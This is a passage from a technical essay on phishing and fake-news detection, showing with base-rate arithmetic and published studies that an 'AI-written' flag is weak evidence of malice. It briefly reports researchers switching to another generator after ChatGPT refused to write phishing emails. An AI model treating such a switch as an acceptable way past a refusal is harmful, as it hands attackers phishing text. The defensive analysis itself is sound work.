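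Bayes' rule also works backwards, from the precision an organisation wants to the benign flag rate it can afford. For half of the flags to be real, the screen must flag as many malicious messages as harmless ones:

prevalence × sensitivity = (1 − prevalence) × benign flag rate

If one message in 10,000 is an attack and a detector catches 76% of attacks, it can flag only about 0.0076% of harmless messages, or one in 13,000, for half of its flags to be correct (a precision of 50%). The content detector flags 0.1%, which is 13 times too many. At a precision of 10%, the limit rises ninefold to about 0.07%, which the content detector still slightly exceeds.

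Detectors that look for signs of an attack can meet this requirement. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) reports that Microsoft's filter wrongly blocks 0.001% of clean mail. The article does not define the denominator, but if it is all clean mail, the rate is the one in 100,000 that Axelsson asked for. Cidon and colleagues aimed for at most one false alarm per million emails, so that an organisation with 10,000 employees would see about one a day. Their complete system raised one false alarm per 5.3 million emails. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a detector for phishing from colleagues' hijacked accounts that raised fewer than four per million. Proofpoint advertises fewer than one per 30 million. Most of these numbers come from companies that measured their own products, but they are all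 far below 0.0076%.

Improving the detector cannot bring a provenance screen's benign flag rate that low, because the screen also flags honest AI-written mail. If the signal never flags human-written text and catches 95% of AI-written text, the benign flag rate is 95% of the share of benign mail that is AI-written. That share would have to be below about 0.008% to meet the target.

| Share of mail that is malicious | Benign flag rate needed for 50% precision | Largest tolerable benign AI share |
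|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.77% | 0.81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.076% | 0.080% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0076% | 0.0080% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000076% | 0.000080% |

At one attack in 10,000 messages, at most one honest message in 12,500 could be AI-written. The lowest estimate of b in the previous section, 4% for Etsy listings, is 500 times that limit, and the share among recent web pages is about 4,000 times the limit.

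To show that a screen meets the requirement, a gateway would have to run it over nearly 40,000 harmless messages without a single flag, because zero errors in n trials rule out only error rates above about 3 ÷ n. If one message in a million were an attack, the gateway would need about four million harmless messages.

### When acting on a flag is worth the cost

Half is a sensible target for precision if each alarm takes up scarce attention. Other actions are cheaper, and a low precision may be enough to justify them. Let F be the cost of acting on a harmless message and M the loss that acting on a malicious one prevents. If a share P of the flagged messages is malicious, acting on every flag wastes (1 − P) × F per message on average, and doing nothing loses P × M. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

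precision > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, an alarm is justified when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%.

Abnormal Security's *CISO Guide to Business Email Compromise* (2024) quotes FBI figures of 21,489 victims of this fraud in 2023 and an average loss of more than $137,000. That average covers only attacks in which somebody sent money, but M has to be an average over failed attacks too, and most delivered attacks fail. If one in 1,000 succeeds, M is $137. Using $137,000 as M, with $5 for a five-minute review, would give a threshold of 0.004%. At one attack in 10,000 emails, that would justify reviewing every message, flagged or not.

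With M at $137, a $5 review pays off when precision is above 3.5%. Reviewing the content detector's flags therefore pays off at one attack in 10,000, where their precision is 7%, but not at one in a million. The provenance screen's flags have a precision of 0.013%, about a 250th of what the review would need.

A warning banner is much cheaper. Suppose each needless warning costs one cent in lost attention and that a warning prevents every loss. The threshold is then 0.007%, and a warning on messages with a provenance flag would pay, even though only one in 7,500 of them is malicious. But the result is fragile:

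- If the warning prevents only half of the losses, the threshold rises to 0.015%, and no provenance flag justifies a warning.
- If a needless warning costs half a cent, the threshold falls to 0.004%. Messages without a flag, 0.006% of which are malicious, then deserve a warning too, so the gateway could put the banner on everything and switch the provenance screen off.

The provenance flag changes the decision only when the threshold lies between 0.006% and 0.013%. The content detector changes it when the threshold lies between 0.002% and 7%, a much wider range, because the messages it flags are nearly 3,000 times as likely to be malicious as those it doesn't.

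The rule also assumes that each warning has the same benefits and drawbacks however many came before it, which is probably false. If 57% of harmless mail carries a banner, employees will learn to ignore the banner, and they may also ignore better-founded warnings that look similar.

### Why rarity and weak evidence need different remedies

The rarity of attacks lowers the precision of both screens in these examples. The provenance screen's flags also carry almost no information, since its likelihood ratio is 1.33, compared with 760 for the content detector. Suppose employees forward suspicious mail to the security team and half of it is malicious. A flag from the content detector then raises the probability that a message is an attack from 50% to 99.9%, while a flag from the provenance screen raises it only to 57%.

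A team can therefore compensate for the rarity of attacks by lowering the benign flag rate, requiring a second piece of evidence before raising an alarm, or applying the screen where attacks are common. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses another response, waiting after a signal before acting on it, and calculates how long to wait. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring all signals makes the system useless.

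Waiting for more flags helps only if each one adds information. At a base rate of one attack in 10,000, two independent flags from the content detector would make an attack more likely than not. The provenance screen would need 33 independent flags. In practice its flags would not be independent, because a sales assistant who drafts every email with Claude will trigger the screen 33 times without doing anything wrong.

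If honest senders and attackers use AI equally often, even a signal that identifies AI text perfectly does not change the odds that a message is an attack. The flag is then not worth using, however common attacks are and whatever the burden of reviews, warnings or missed attacks.

The two problems can also occur separately. If only 2% of harmless mail were AI-written, the provenance screen's likelihood ratio would be about 40, so a flag would be real evidence of an attack. But with one attack in 10,000 messages, the screen's precision would still be 0.4%. That would be too low to justify a $5 review of each flagged message, but high enough to justify a one-cent warning, even if the warning prevented only a tenth of the losses.

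## Experiments in which AI style was taken for a sign of harm

If honest people use AI too, AI style alone is weak evidence that a message is harmful. Several experiments have tested this by measuring how well classifiers separate harmful from harmless text when a language model wrote both. The earliest concern false news, and later ones phishing.

### True and false text from the same model

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) built two such tests in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry means inferring something about a text from its style. For their classifier they used Grover, a program that could write news articles and recognise machine-made ones, and they retrained it on examples from each test before measuring its performance.

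The first test imitated auto-completion. The researchers took CNN articles paired with questions, removed the sentence containing the answer, and had Grover write a replacement. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false by hand. The true answers represented an honest user who keeps only correct suggestions, and the false ones represented a deceiver who keeps only wrong ones.

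The second test imitated editing help. The researchers deleted some instances of "not" and "no" from New York Times articles and added the same number elsewhere, using GPT-2 to find the most natural places. Many of the changed sentences stated the opposite of the original.

For comparison, they also trained the classifier to tell human from machine text.

| What the classifier had to separate | Accuracy |
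|---|---|
| True from false answers, all by the same model | 71% |
| The same, answers of up to 10 words | 62% |
| Original articles from articles with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| The same, with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| Human-written from model-written answers | 83% |
| Human-written articles from articles with one model-written sentence at the end | 95% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The classifier could spot a single machine-written sentence in a long article, but it was much worse at judging whether such a sentence was true. Assuming both classes were equally common, its precision and sensitivity on the answers imply that a flag multiplied the odds of AI authorship by about 4.5 and the odds of falsehood by about 2.6. With two negations changed, a flag multiplied the odds of falsehood by only 1.1.

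Even the 71% may overstate what the classifier learned about truth. An answer counted as false if it contained one false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a simple program that used only length reached 56%.

Earlier studies had detected human deception from style, because people write differently when they lie. Schuster and colleagues concluded that a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style. A volunteer who read about 100 of the answers scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, slightly below the classifier's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84.

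### Fake-news classifiers that flagged true AI-written articles

Grover and GPT-2 are now very old models, and ChatGPT made the same question practical. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) tested it on ordinary fake-news classifiers. The study used two collections of human-written true and false articles, one of celebrity gossip (GossipCop) and one of political news (PolitiFact). ChatGPT then wrote new false articles from the titles and descriptions of the false ones.

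The researchers trained ten classifiers on human-written true articles, human-written false articles and AI-written false articles. The training set contained no true AI-written articles. To see what the classifiers had learned, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles and ran the classifiers on the paraphrases.

| Share flagged as fake (range over ten classifiers) | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
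|---|---|---|
| False, AI-written | 98–99.9% | 99–100% |
| False, human-written | 56–78% | 30–68% |
| True, AI-paraphrased | 42–76% | 40–74% |
| True, human-written | 7–20% | 9–70% |

The classifiers caught nearly every false article written by AI, but they also flagged about half of the true articles that ChatGPT had reworded and missed many false articles written by people. The PolitiFact figures are less precise because that collection had only 97 articles in each of the first three groups.

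On GossipCop, one of the classifiers, the large version of RoBERTa, flagged 99.9% of false AI-written articles and 76% of true ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.3, so a flag on an AI-written article was only weak evidence that the article was false. On human-written articles, it flagged 78% of false ones and 19% of true ones, a ratio of 4.1. The classifier had learned something about false news, but AI style led it to flag most true articles too.

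Su and colleagues tried two fixes. Removing style features that differed between human and AI falsehoods helped only a little. On GossipCop, a simple statistical model then caught 54% of human-written falsehoods, up from 47%, but it also flagged more true articles. Adding true AI-paraphrased articles to the training set worked far better. The ten classifiers then wrongly flagged fewer of these articles, 5% to 11% on GossipCop and 3% to 12% on PolitiFact. They also caught more human-written falsehoods than before in 19 of 20 comparisons.

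These gains may be somewhat inflated. ChatGPT wrote the false articles from a title and a short description, but it wrote the true ones by rewording a complete article. A classifier could have learned to tell the two procedures apart, which would not help it catch a forger who rewords a complete article and changes one fact. Schuster and colleagues tested a similar case, and their classifier did much worse.

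### How the training mixture decides what AI style means

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) followed this up in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* by varying the mix of human-written and AI-written articles in the training data. The true articles were all human-written, half AI-written or all AI-written, and the AI-written share of the false articles ranged from none to all. The table shows results for the large RoBERTa model on GossipCop.

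| True articles in training | False articles in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | Fairly even accuracy on all four kinds of article |
| All human | One-third AI | Catches about 99% of AI-written falsehoods, but accuracy on true AI-written articles drops sharply |
| Half AI | All human | Catches 80% of human-written falsehoods and 20% of AI-written ones |
| Half AI | All AI | Catches 26% of human-written falsehoods |
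| All AI | All human | Catches 4% of AI-written falsehoods |
| All AI | One-third AI | Catches 98% of AI-written falsehoods |

How these classifiers treat AI style depends on their training data. The classifier treated AI style as a sign of falsehood when every AI-written training article was false, and as a sign of truth when every one was true. In the second case, it passed 96% of the AI-written falsehoods.

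The first row shows that a classifier trained without AI text could still judge AI text reasonably well. Su and colleagues therefore recommend training on human-written articles alone when the test articles resemble the training articles and the number of AI-written ones is unknown. The advice is weaker when the subject changes. Classifiers trained on gossip lost accuracy on political news, and for most models and kinds of article the loss was smaller if the training set had included equal numbers of all four kinds. RoBERTa's accuracy on human-written falsehoods fell by 16 percentage points after human-only training and by 6 after mixed training.

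The experiment used one generator, ChatGPT, and treated every article as either human-written or AI-written. Su and colleagues did not test mixed authorship, which they say is more likely in practice.

### Phishing collections in which nearly all AI text is malicious

Phishing researchers have often built the kind of training set that misled the fake-news classifiers. Because they want to study attacks, they generate the phishing emails with a language model and take the harmless ones from an old archive.

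Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, generated 865 phishing emails with DeepAI after ChatGPT and other chatbots refused. They compared these with emails from the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, with "Nigerian prince" scams, and with an older collection of ordinary mail and spam. One of their programs sorted the four groups with 99.3% accuracy, and they suggested that such tools could warn users.

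The program classified the emails accurately, but the four groups differ in author, subject and age, so it could have done well by recognising office mail from the Enron era or by recognising AI prose. The test included no harmless AI-written emails, so it does not measure how often the program would flag one. Some of the phishing emails would pass for honest marketing. One invites "Piper" to a pet wellness workshop and promises "heartwarming tips". A real pet shop that asked the same model for an invitation would probably get something very similar, apart from the link.

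In *David versus Goliath*, a 2024 conference paper, Greco, Desolda and colleagues built models to distinguish human-written phishing emails from ones generated by WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, using 1,000 of each. Their best model identified the source with 99.78% accuracy. Because every email was phishing, this accuracy doesn't measure how well the model detects malice. Greco and colleagues wanted a program that runs after another filter has judged an email suspicious and tells the user that an AI probably wrote it. A gateway that ran the same model on all its mail to find threats would be using it for a task it wasn't trained to do.

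A more recent collection does include harmless AI-written mail, but not much of it. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, list these totals:

| Emails in the corpus | Phishing | Legitimate | Share that is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real-world collections | 94,315 | 528,685 | 15% |
| Generated by language models | 41,333 | 6,242 | 87% |

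In this corpus, AI wrote 30% of the malicious messages (m) and 1.2% of the benign ones (b), so a perfect AI detector would have a likelihood ratio of 26 for phishing. That ratio reflects the researchers' choices about what to generate, but a classifier trained on the raw corpus would learn it as if it held for real email. If honest senders used AI for a third of their messages and attackers still used it for 30% of theirs, the true ratio would be 0.9.

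Before training, Eskandarian and colleagues drew a roughly balanced set of phishing and legitimate emails from the raw corpus and removed about 10,000 near-duplicates, leaving about 14,000 emails. Reusing the full corpus without balancing it would bring the imbalance back.

### Phishing filters on harmless AI-written mail

Commercial mail filters use far more than wording, so they might avoid this mistake. Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They also sent legitimate emails that the model had written. Teesside University's summary of the study gives these results:

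| Mail service | AI-written phishing stopped | Legitimate AI-written mail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 90% | 58–66% |
| Gmail | 14% | not given |
| Outlook | 4% | 0% |

A Yahoo flag on one of these AI-written emails was weak evidence of phishing, since its likelihood ratio was between 1.4 and 1.6 (last column). Yahoo looks like the best filter only in the other columns. Outlook passed all the legitimate emails but also nearly all the phishing.

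The sample is too small to rank the services. Outlook's 4% is two or three emails. If the legitimate set was also about 63 emails, zero flags is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, so Outlook may not have been distinguishing the two groups. The summary also doesn't include a spam rate for human-written emails sent in the same way. Yahoo may have reacted to unfamiliar sending accounts or to a burst of similar messages, so the test doesn't establish that AI style caused the false alarms.

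The same study trained an XGBoost classifier on 60 measures of style, such as the number of imperative verbs and the density of clauses, and it reached 96% accuracy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) later tested this classifier and nine other phishing detectors, without retraining them, in *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing that they have since updated. Five of the ten detectors came from academic papers and five from industry. The test data were public collections that the detectors' makers had not reported using for training.

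Nine of the ten detectors had a lower *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) on AI-written text than on human-written text. The MCC is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

| Detector | MCC, human-written text | MCC, AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (Opara and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
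| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SpamScanner | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| PiMRef | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.08 | −0.04 |

T5-Phishing did no better than guessing on either kind of text. Eskandarian and colleagues report that it had identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails in its developers' own test. Near-perfect scores on researchers' own data have evidently been a poor guide to performance on other data.

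Chen and colleagues caution that mislabelled emails, missing signals such as sender reputation, and differences between the collections may explain some of the drop. They also say their results do not mean that AI-written phishing is always harder to detect.

MCC combines missed phishing with false alarms on harmless mail, so a low score does not reveal which error is responsible. One pair of results shows how much this can hide. On phishing that DeepSeek's model wrote, SecureNet and XGBoost had almost the same MCC, 0.196 and 0.197. But SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing and XGBoost caught 87.8%. If the test contained equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails, then

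MCC = (s − f) ÷ √[(s + f)(2 − s − f)]

where s is the share of phishing flagged and f the share of harmless mail flagged. Solving for f gives about 0% for SecureNet and about 72% for XGBoost. With four harmless emails for every phishing email, XGBoost's rate would still be about 65%. One program let nearly everything through and the other flagged most of the harmless mail, yet the score rates them as equals.

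Changing the language model while keeping the prompts and procedure fixed also significantly changed every detector's detection rate. Phishing text from a Gemini model included an instruction to visit a specific web address or page in 84% of cases, compared with 37% for a GPT model. A filter trained on one model's output may therefore fail on another's.

Eskandarian and colleagues' tests are also hard to interpret because they lack separate error rates. The researchers trained a simple neural network on real-world mail and tested it on generated mail. Precision fell from 87% on real-world mail to 72% on generated mail, while sensitivity rose from 84% to 96%. The paper defines phishing as the positive class, which would mean the network wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless real-world emails and 33% of harmless generated ones.

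But the scores also imply that about 46% of the 13,692 emails, or roughly 6,300, were positives. That is close to the corpus's 6,242 generated legitimate emails, so the software may have counted legitimate mail as the positive class. If it did, the network passed nearly all the harmless generated mail and missed a third of the generated phishing. A gateway's operator would draw opposite conclusions depending on which class was positive.

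Mixing the sources in training helped. Eskandarian and colleagues' final model reached 97% accuracy when trained and tested on mail from both sources, compared with about 90% when trained on one source and tested on the other.

### Testing harmless AI-written mail separately

A filter's training set needs enough harmless AI-written messages that AI style no longer predicts the label. If that is impossible, leaving AI text out of both classes is safer than putting it in only one.

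The harmless messages should resemble the malicious ones in everything except intent, so an archive of Enron mail is unsuitable. They should come from the same language models, have similar lengths and cover the same subjects, such as invoices, password resets and event invitations. Some should be human drafts that a model has polished.

A single overall false-positive rate in testing can hide a filter's tendency to treat AI style as a sign of harm. Suppose a filter flagged every harmless AI-written email and no other harmless email. On the legitimate mail in Eskandarian and colleagues' raw corpus, where 1.2% is AI-written, its false-positive rate would be 1.2%. At a company where a third of harmless mail is AI-written, the same filter's rate would be 33%.

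A test should therefore report four flag rates:

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | false-positive rate | false-positive rate |
| Malicious | sensitivity | sensitivity |

Dividing the lower figure in each column by the upper one gives one likelihood ratio for human-written mail and one for AI-written mail. If the ratio for AI-written mail is close to 1, the filter cannot distinguish harmful from harmless AI text, however many AI-written attacks it catches. On GossipCop, for example, RoBERTa's ratio was 4.1 for human-written text and 1.3 for AI-written text.

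A test needs a large group of harmless AI-written texts. Even if a filter flagged none of the 6,242 in Eskandarian and colleagues' corpus, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000. That is well above the one in 13,000 that a gateway needs when one message in 10,000 is an attack.

Better training data can stop a filter from treating AI style as a sign of an attack, but the remaining wording may still not distinguish attacks from legitimate mail. Phishing usually asks the reader to do something, which gives a filter more evidence than a false sentence in a news story does. However, in an earlier version of their review, Chen and colleagues found that the AI-written phishing their detectors missed made softer, less urgent requests than the phishing the detectors caught, so it read more like ordinary correspondence.

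## Combining provenance with other evidence

When a gateway cannot tell an attack from ordinary mail by the wording, it needs other evidence, such as an unfamiliar sender or a request to pay into a new account. An AI flag can add to that evidence, because each piece multiplies the odds of an attack by its own likelihood ratio.

Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack. A rule picks out emails in which an unfamiliar address asks the accounts department to use new bank details, and such emails are 500 times as common among attacks as among harmless messages. A match raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 33%. If attackers use AI for 80% of their messages and honest senders for 60%, an AI flag multiplies the odds by 1.33 and raises the probability to 40%. If honest senders use AI for only 20%, the flag multiplies the odds by 4 and the probability becomes 67%. Without the other evidence,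 the same flags would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.13% or 0.4%.

A likelihood ratio of 500 is a demanding assumption, because the evidence can then appear in at most 0.2% of harmless mail. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, studied 372.5 million emails at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. About 1.35 million of them, or 0.36%, came from an address that the sender's name had never used before. Many had innocent explanations, such as a personal account or two people with the same name. At that rate, a new address alone could have a ratio of at most about 280, and the changed bank details would have to raise it to 500.

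The table covers a million messages, 1,000 of them malicious. The rule selects half of the attacks (500) and 0.1% of the harmless messages (999).

| Messages the rule selected | Benign AI share 60% | Benign AI share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI flag | 380 attacks, 570 harmless | 380 attacks, 191 harmless |
| Precision with a flag | 40% | 67% |
| Without an AI flag | 120 attacks, 429 harmless | 120 attacks, 808 harmless |
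| Precision without a flag | 22% | 13% |

The flag can help an analyst decide what to read first. If 20% of benign messages are AI-written, an analyst who reads the 571 flagged messages finds 380 attacks, compared with about 190 from reading 571 of the selected messages at random. If 60% are AI-written, reading the 950 flagged messages finds the same 380 attacks, compared with about 317 from a random choice. But the unflagged messages still contain 120 attacks, so the analyst cannot discard them.

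### The AI share among messages already selected

These figures assume that honest senders use AI as often in the selected messages as in the rest of their mail. The general formula drops that assumption:

odds after both = odds before × ratio of the other evidence × ratio of the flag among messages with that evidence

The relevant benign AI share is therefore the one among harmless messages that the rule has already selected. A rule that looks for unfamiliar senders will select many sales offers, and Litmus' *The Dangers of Generative AI in Email Marketing* calls generative AI a standard part of the marketer's workflow. If honest senders wrote 80% of the selected harmless messages with AI, the same share as for attackers' messages, the flag would leave the probability of an attack at 33%. If they wrote 90% with AI, the flag would lower it to 31%.

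Selection can also make a flag more informative. If most honest notices of new bank details came from old accounting templates and only 5% were AI-written, a flag would raise the probability of fraud from 33% to 89%.

Some filters raise the AI-written share of the harmless mail they select. Suppose a text classifier has learned to associate AI style with phishing, and selects 0.5% of harmless AI-written mail but only 0.1% of harmless human-written mail. If 20% of all harmless mail is AI-written, AI-written mail will make up 56% of the harmless mail the classifier selects. Because the classifier has already used AI style as evidence, a separate AI flag adds a likelihood ratio of 1.4, where the operator might have expected 4.

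### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each class, meaning that among attacks, and separately among harmless messages, one signal does not make another more or less likely. Traces of AI use often break this condition because they have a common cause. For example, rounded boxes, colour gradients and wordy comments in an email's HTML may all appear because a model wrote it.

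Suppose, using invented figures, that AI models wrote the HTML of 60% of malicious emails and 20% of harmless ones. Suppose also that each trace of AI coding appears in 40% of AI-coded emails and 2% of the others, and that the traces occur independently of one another within each of these two groups.

| Traces found | Ratio if multiplied as independent | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
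| 2 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 17 | 3.0 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 3.0 |

After two traces, the gateway can be nearly certain that a model wrote the code. More traces cannot raise the likelihood ratio above 60 ÷ 20, which is also the limit for a perfect AI detector. An operator who multiplied the ratios of three traces would raise a probability of 33% to 90%, when the correct figure is 60%. A gateway makes the same error if it counts a detector's verdict and a watermark as independent evidence of a threat.

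One remedy is to estimate the weights of all signals together, for example with logistic regression, which adds up weighted signals to get the logarithm of the odds. When two signals nearly duplicate each other, the fitted weights divide their combined contribution between them. This works only if the training mail has a realistic mix of harmless AI-written messages.

### Detecting attacks and hunting for them

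Security companies disagree about whether AI traces should count in this calculation. MetaCert's *AI makes no difference to detecting phishing* compares AI to a burglar's crowbar, whose origin is irrelevant to keeping the burglar out. Whether a criminal writes a fake login page by hand, copies one, buys a kit or asks a model for one, the defender faces a fake login page. If the resulting pages really were identical, the likelihood ratio of AI use would be exactly 1.

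Proofpoint observed something similar in 2024 about a criminal group it calls TA547. A model had probably written one of the group's scripts, but security tools defended against the attack in the same way. *AI vs AI* (2025), Microsoft's original post on the file-sharing scam of August 2025, describes filters that examine where an attack is hosted, what techniques it uses, whom it imitates and how it arrives. Most of this evidence stays the same when an attacker uses AI. Microsoft's list of what exposed the campaign includes the self-addressed message, the misleading file name, disguised code in the attachment and a phishing site that tracked visitors and fingerprinted their browsers.

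Wescott counts Microsoft among those who think AI traces are unimportant, although Microsoft's post also suggests that they can become detection signals. He accepts that the traces are "in no way load bearing" and that the attack was stopped without them, but sees no reason to ignore a signal that can strengthen an existing rule. His employer, Sublime Security, calls AI traces noisy and unreliable as a standalone method in its webinar announcement, *AI signals in email attacks* (2026). Both sides therefore reject blocking mail just because it looks AI-written, but they disagree about whether the traces add anything when other evidence is available.

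MetaCert's premise fails for at least some attacks, because AI use can change the message. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) describes an extortion email that still contained the model's introduction, "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections:". A fake Walmart reward email repeated the recipient's address 15 times and contained two hidden blocks of invented conversation about lunch orders, apparently to make the text look harmless to scanners. But neither KnowBe4 nor Wescott gives the rate of such traces in harmless mail, so their likelihood ratios are unknown.

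AI traces are easier to justify using in *threat hunting*, where an analyst searches stored mail for attacks that the filters missed. A detection rule runs on every message, and each false alarm takes time to review, whereas a hunt happens once and the analyst can stop if it finds nothing. Suppose a search for AI traces returns 500 messages, including five attacks. This 1% precision would be poor for a detection rule, but an analyst who needs a few seconds per message can check them all within an hour. One of the five may contain a web address that the analyst can use to find hundreds of copies in other inboxes.

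KnowBe4 also suggests using traces to attribute attacks and group them into campaigns. The benign AI share matters much less there, because the analyst already knows the emails are malicious and wants to know whether they have the same author.

Wescott's sample search is built for threat hunting, though he says users can add its signals to their detection rules. It requires two traces from a list of ten patterns in an email's code, plus a credential-theft classification with more than low confidence. Several of the patterns are common in human work. One matches comments containing the word "footer" or "navigation", and another matches script functions with names like "getUser". All ten concern HTML or scripts, so the search cannot find plain-text requests for bank transfers, a common form of business email compromise.

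The classifier therefore provides most of the evidence, but the traces can justify using it at a looser setting. Suppose a million messages include 100 attacks, and a strict setting catches 60 of them with 100 false alarms. A looser setting would catch 30 more, but with 900 more false alarms. If two traces appear together in 30% of attacks and 10% of harmless messages, requiring both for the additional messages flagged by the looser setting would leave nine extra attacks and 90 extra false alarms. The team gets ten extra false alarms per extra attack instead of 30. The gain is small, and it disappears if the team also requires the traces for messages that the strict setting already catches.

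Wescott warns that traces expire, but honest senders have no reason to remove theirs. If the share of attacks with two traces fell from 30% to 5%, the rule above would catch 1.5 additional attacks for the same 90 false alarms, which is worse than having no trace requirement. A team using such a rule needs to keep measuring both rates and retire the rule when the ratio nears 1. Wescott hopes that old and new traces will overlap long enough for analysts to find the next ones.

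### Cheap filters before costly checks

A gateway can also combine evidence in stages, with a lightweight filter on all mail and a more resource-intensive check on what remains. An attack raises an alarm only if every stage flags it, so each added check lowers sensitivity. Precision rises if the new check removes a larger share of the harmless messages than of the attacks.

Suppose each of two checks catches 90% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless messages. The table starts with the same million messages, 1,000 of them malicious, then adds an AI flag as a third requirement.

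| Stage | Attacks left | Harmless messages left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Costly check | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| AI flag also required, benign AI share 60% | 616 | 57 | 92% |
| AI flag also required, benign AI share 20% | 616 | 19 | 97% |

The resource-intensive check runs on about 11,000 messages instead of a million, and it raises precision more than tenfold while missing 90 attacks. Requiring an AI flag misses another 194 attacks and removes only 43 false alarms if honest senders use AI for 60% of their messages, or 81 if they use it for 20%. A gateway can get some benefit from the flag by using it to order the last queue instead, where it cannot discard an attack.

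A language model could serve as the resource-intensive check. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised 97.25% of the phishing emails in their larger test set and flagged no harmless ones. The model judged whether an email was phishing, not whether AI had written it.

Screening in two stages also makes the required accuracy easier to prove. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the first filter passes on about 90 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages per million. If a second model catches 97% of those attacks, it can wrongly flag 0.87% of the harmless messages and half of its flags will still be attacks. Testing it on about 350 harmless messages without an error would show that its false-positive rate is low enough, compared with nearly 40,000 for a single-stage screen. The 350 must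 come from mail that the first filter has passed on, such as real password resets, which are harder to judge than average mail.

An organisation that installs a new filter rarely has such a sample, so it usually sets the threshold on a public collection of legitimate mail and then applies it to its own. *CyberCane* (2026), which presents a phishing detector, defines the *budget overrun* as the actual false-positive rate on the organisation's mail divided by the planned rate. Overruns multiply across stages. If each check in the table had three times its planned false-positive rate, about 900 harmless messages would remain instead of 100, and precision would fall from 89% to 47%.

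### Ten alerts a day at Lawrence Berkeley

Ho and colleagues wanted to catch *credential spearphishing*, in which an attacker targets particular employees and lures them to a fake login page. They avoided thresholds by starting from the number of alerts the laboratory's security team could handle, and the team set a budget of ten a day.

The system considers only emails in which someone clicked a link, since a fake login page can steal a password only from someone who visits it. It describes each click with four numbers. Two concern the link, and count how many times employees had visited that host before and how many days had passed between their first visit and the email's arrival. The other two concern the sender and depend on the kind of impersonation. For a familiar name with a strange address, for example, the system counts the days on which that name and address had appeared together,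 and the weeks in which someone had sent mail under that name on every weekday.

The system scores each click by counting the other clicks that are no more suspicious on any of the four measures, then reports the clicks with the highest scores. An honest colleague who logs in from a remote town may look odd on one measure, but an attack should look odd on all of them.

Ho and colleagues tested the system on 1,232 days of mail. The table counts each campaign once, although some may have contained several emails.

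| Step | Messages per day | Messages per spearphishing campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All email | 263,000 | 17 million |
| Emails with a clicked link | 1,400 | 93,000 |
| Alerts | 10 | 725 |
| Alerts that needed a closer look | 0.2 | 14 |

The system caught 17 of 19 campaigns (89%) with a false-positive rate of 0.004%. The precision of its alerts was only about 0.14%, far below the 50% that Axelsson asked for. The system was still practical because analysts could dismiss more than 98% of the alerts in about two seconds each, from the subject line, sender and link. The rest took about 30 seconds each. For 300 alerts a month, that comes to 13 minutes, consistent with the team's report of less than 15. Analysts spent roughly half an hour for each campaign caught.

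The 89% is less certain than it looks because 12 of the 19 campaigns were found only when staff reviewed alerts from earlier versions of the same detector, and the test could not include attacks that nobody had found. The system caught six of the seven successful attacks that the laboratory already had on record.

Standard anomaly detectors with the same four numbers and the same alert budget caught three or four of the 19. To catch 17, the best of them needed 91 alerts a day and the worst 2,455. They used up their alerts on clicks that were unusual in only one respect, or unusual in a harmless way, such as clicks on links to exceptionally popular sites.

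If honest behaviour becomes more unusual, a threshold produces more alarms, while a ranking with a fixed alarm budget produces about the same number but pushes some attacks below the cut-off. Ho and colleagues note that several campaigns on one day could crowd each other out of the budget. If the ranking also counted AI use, honest senders would push some attacks below the cut-off as they adopted AI.

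An AI-text flag would probably not have saved analysts much work either. Many of the alerts they dismissed were advertisements, with subject lines such as "Never Lose Your Keys, Wallet, or Purse Again!", and marketers today would often write those with AI. If half of the harmless alerts were AI-written, a flag could improve the odds that an alert was a real threat from one in 725 to one in 363 at best, and analysts already need only two seconds per alert.

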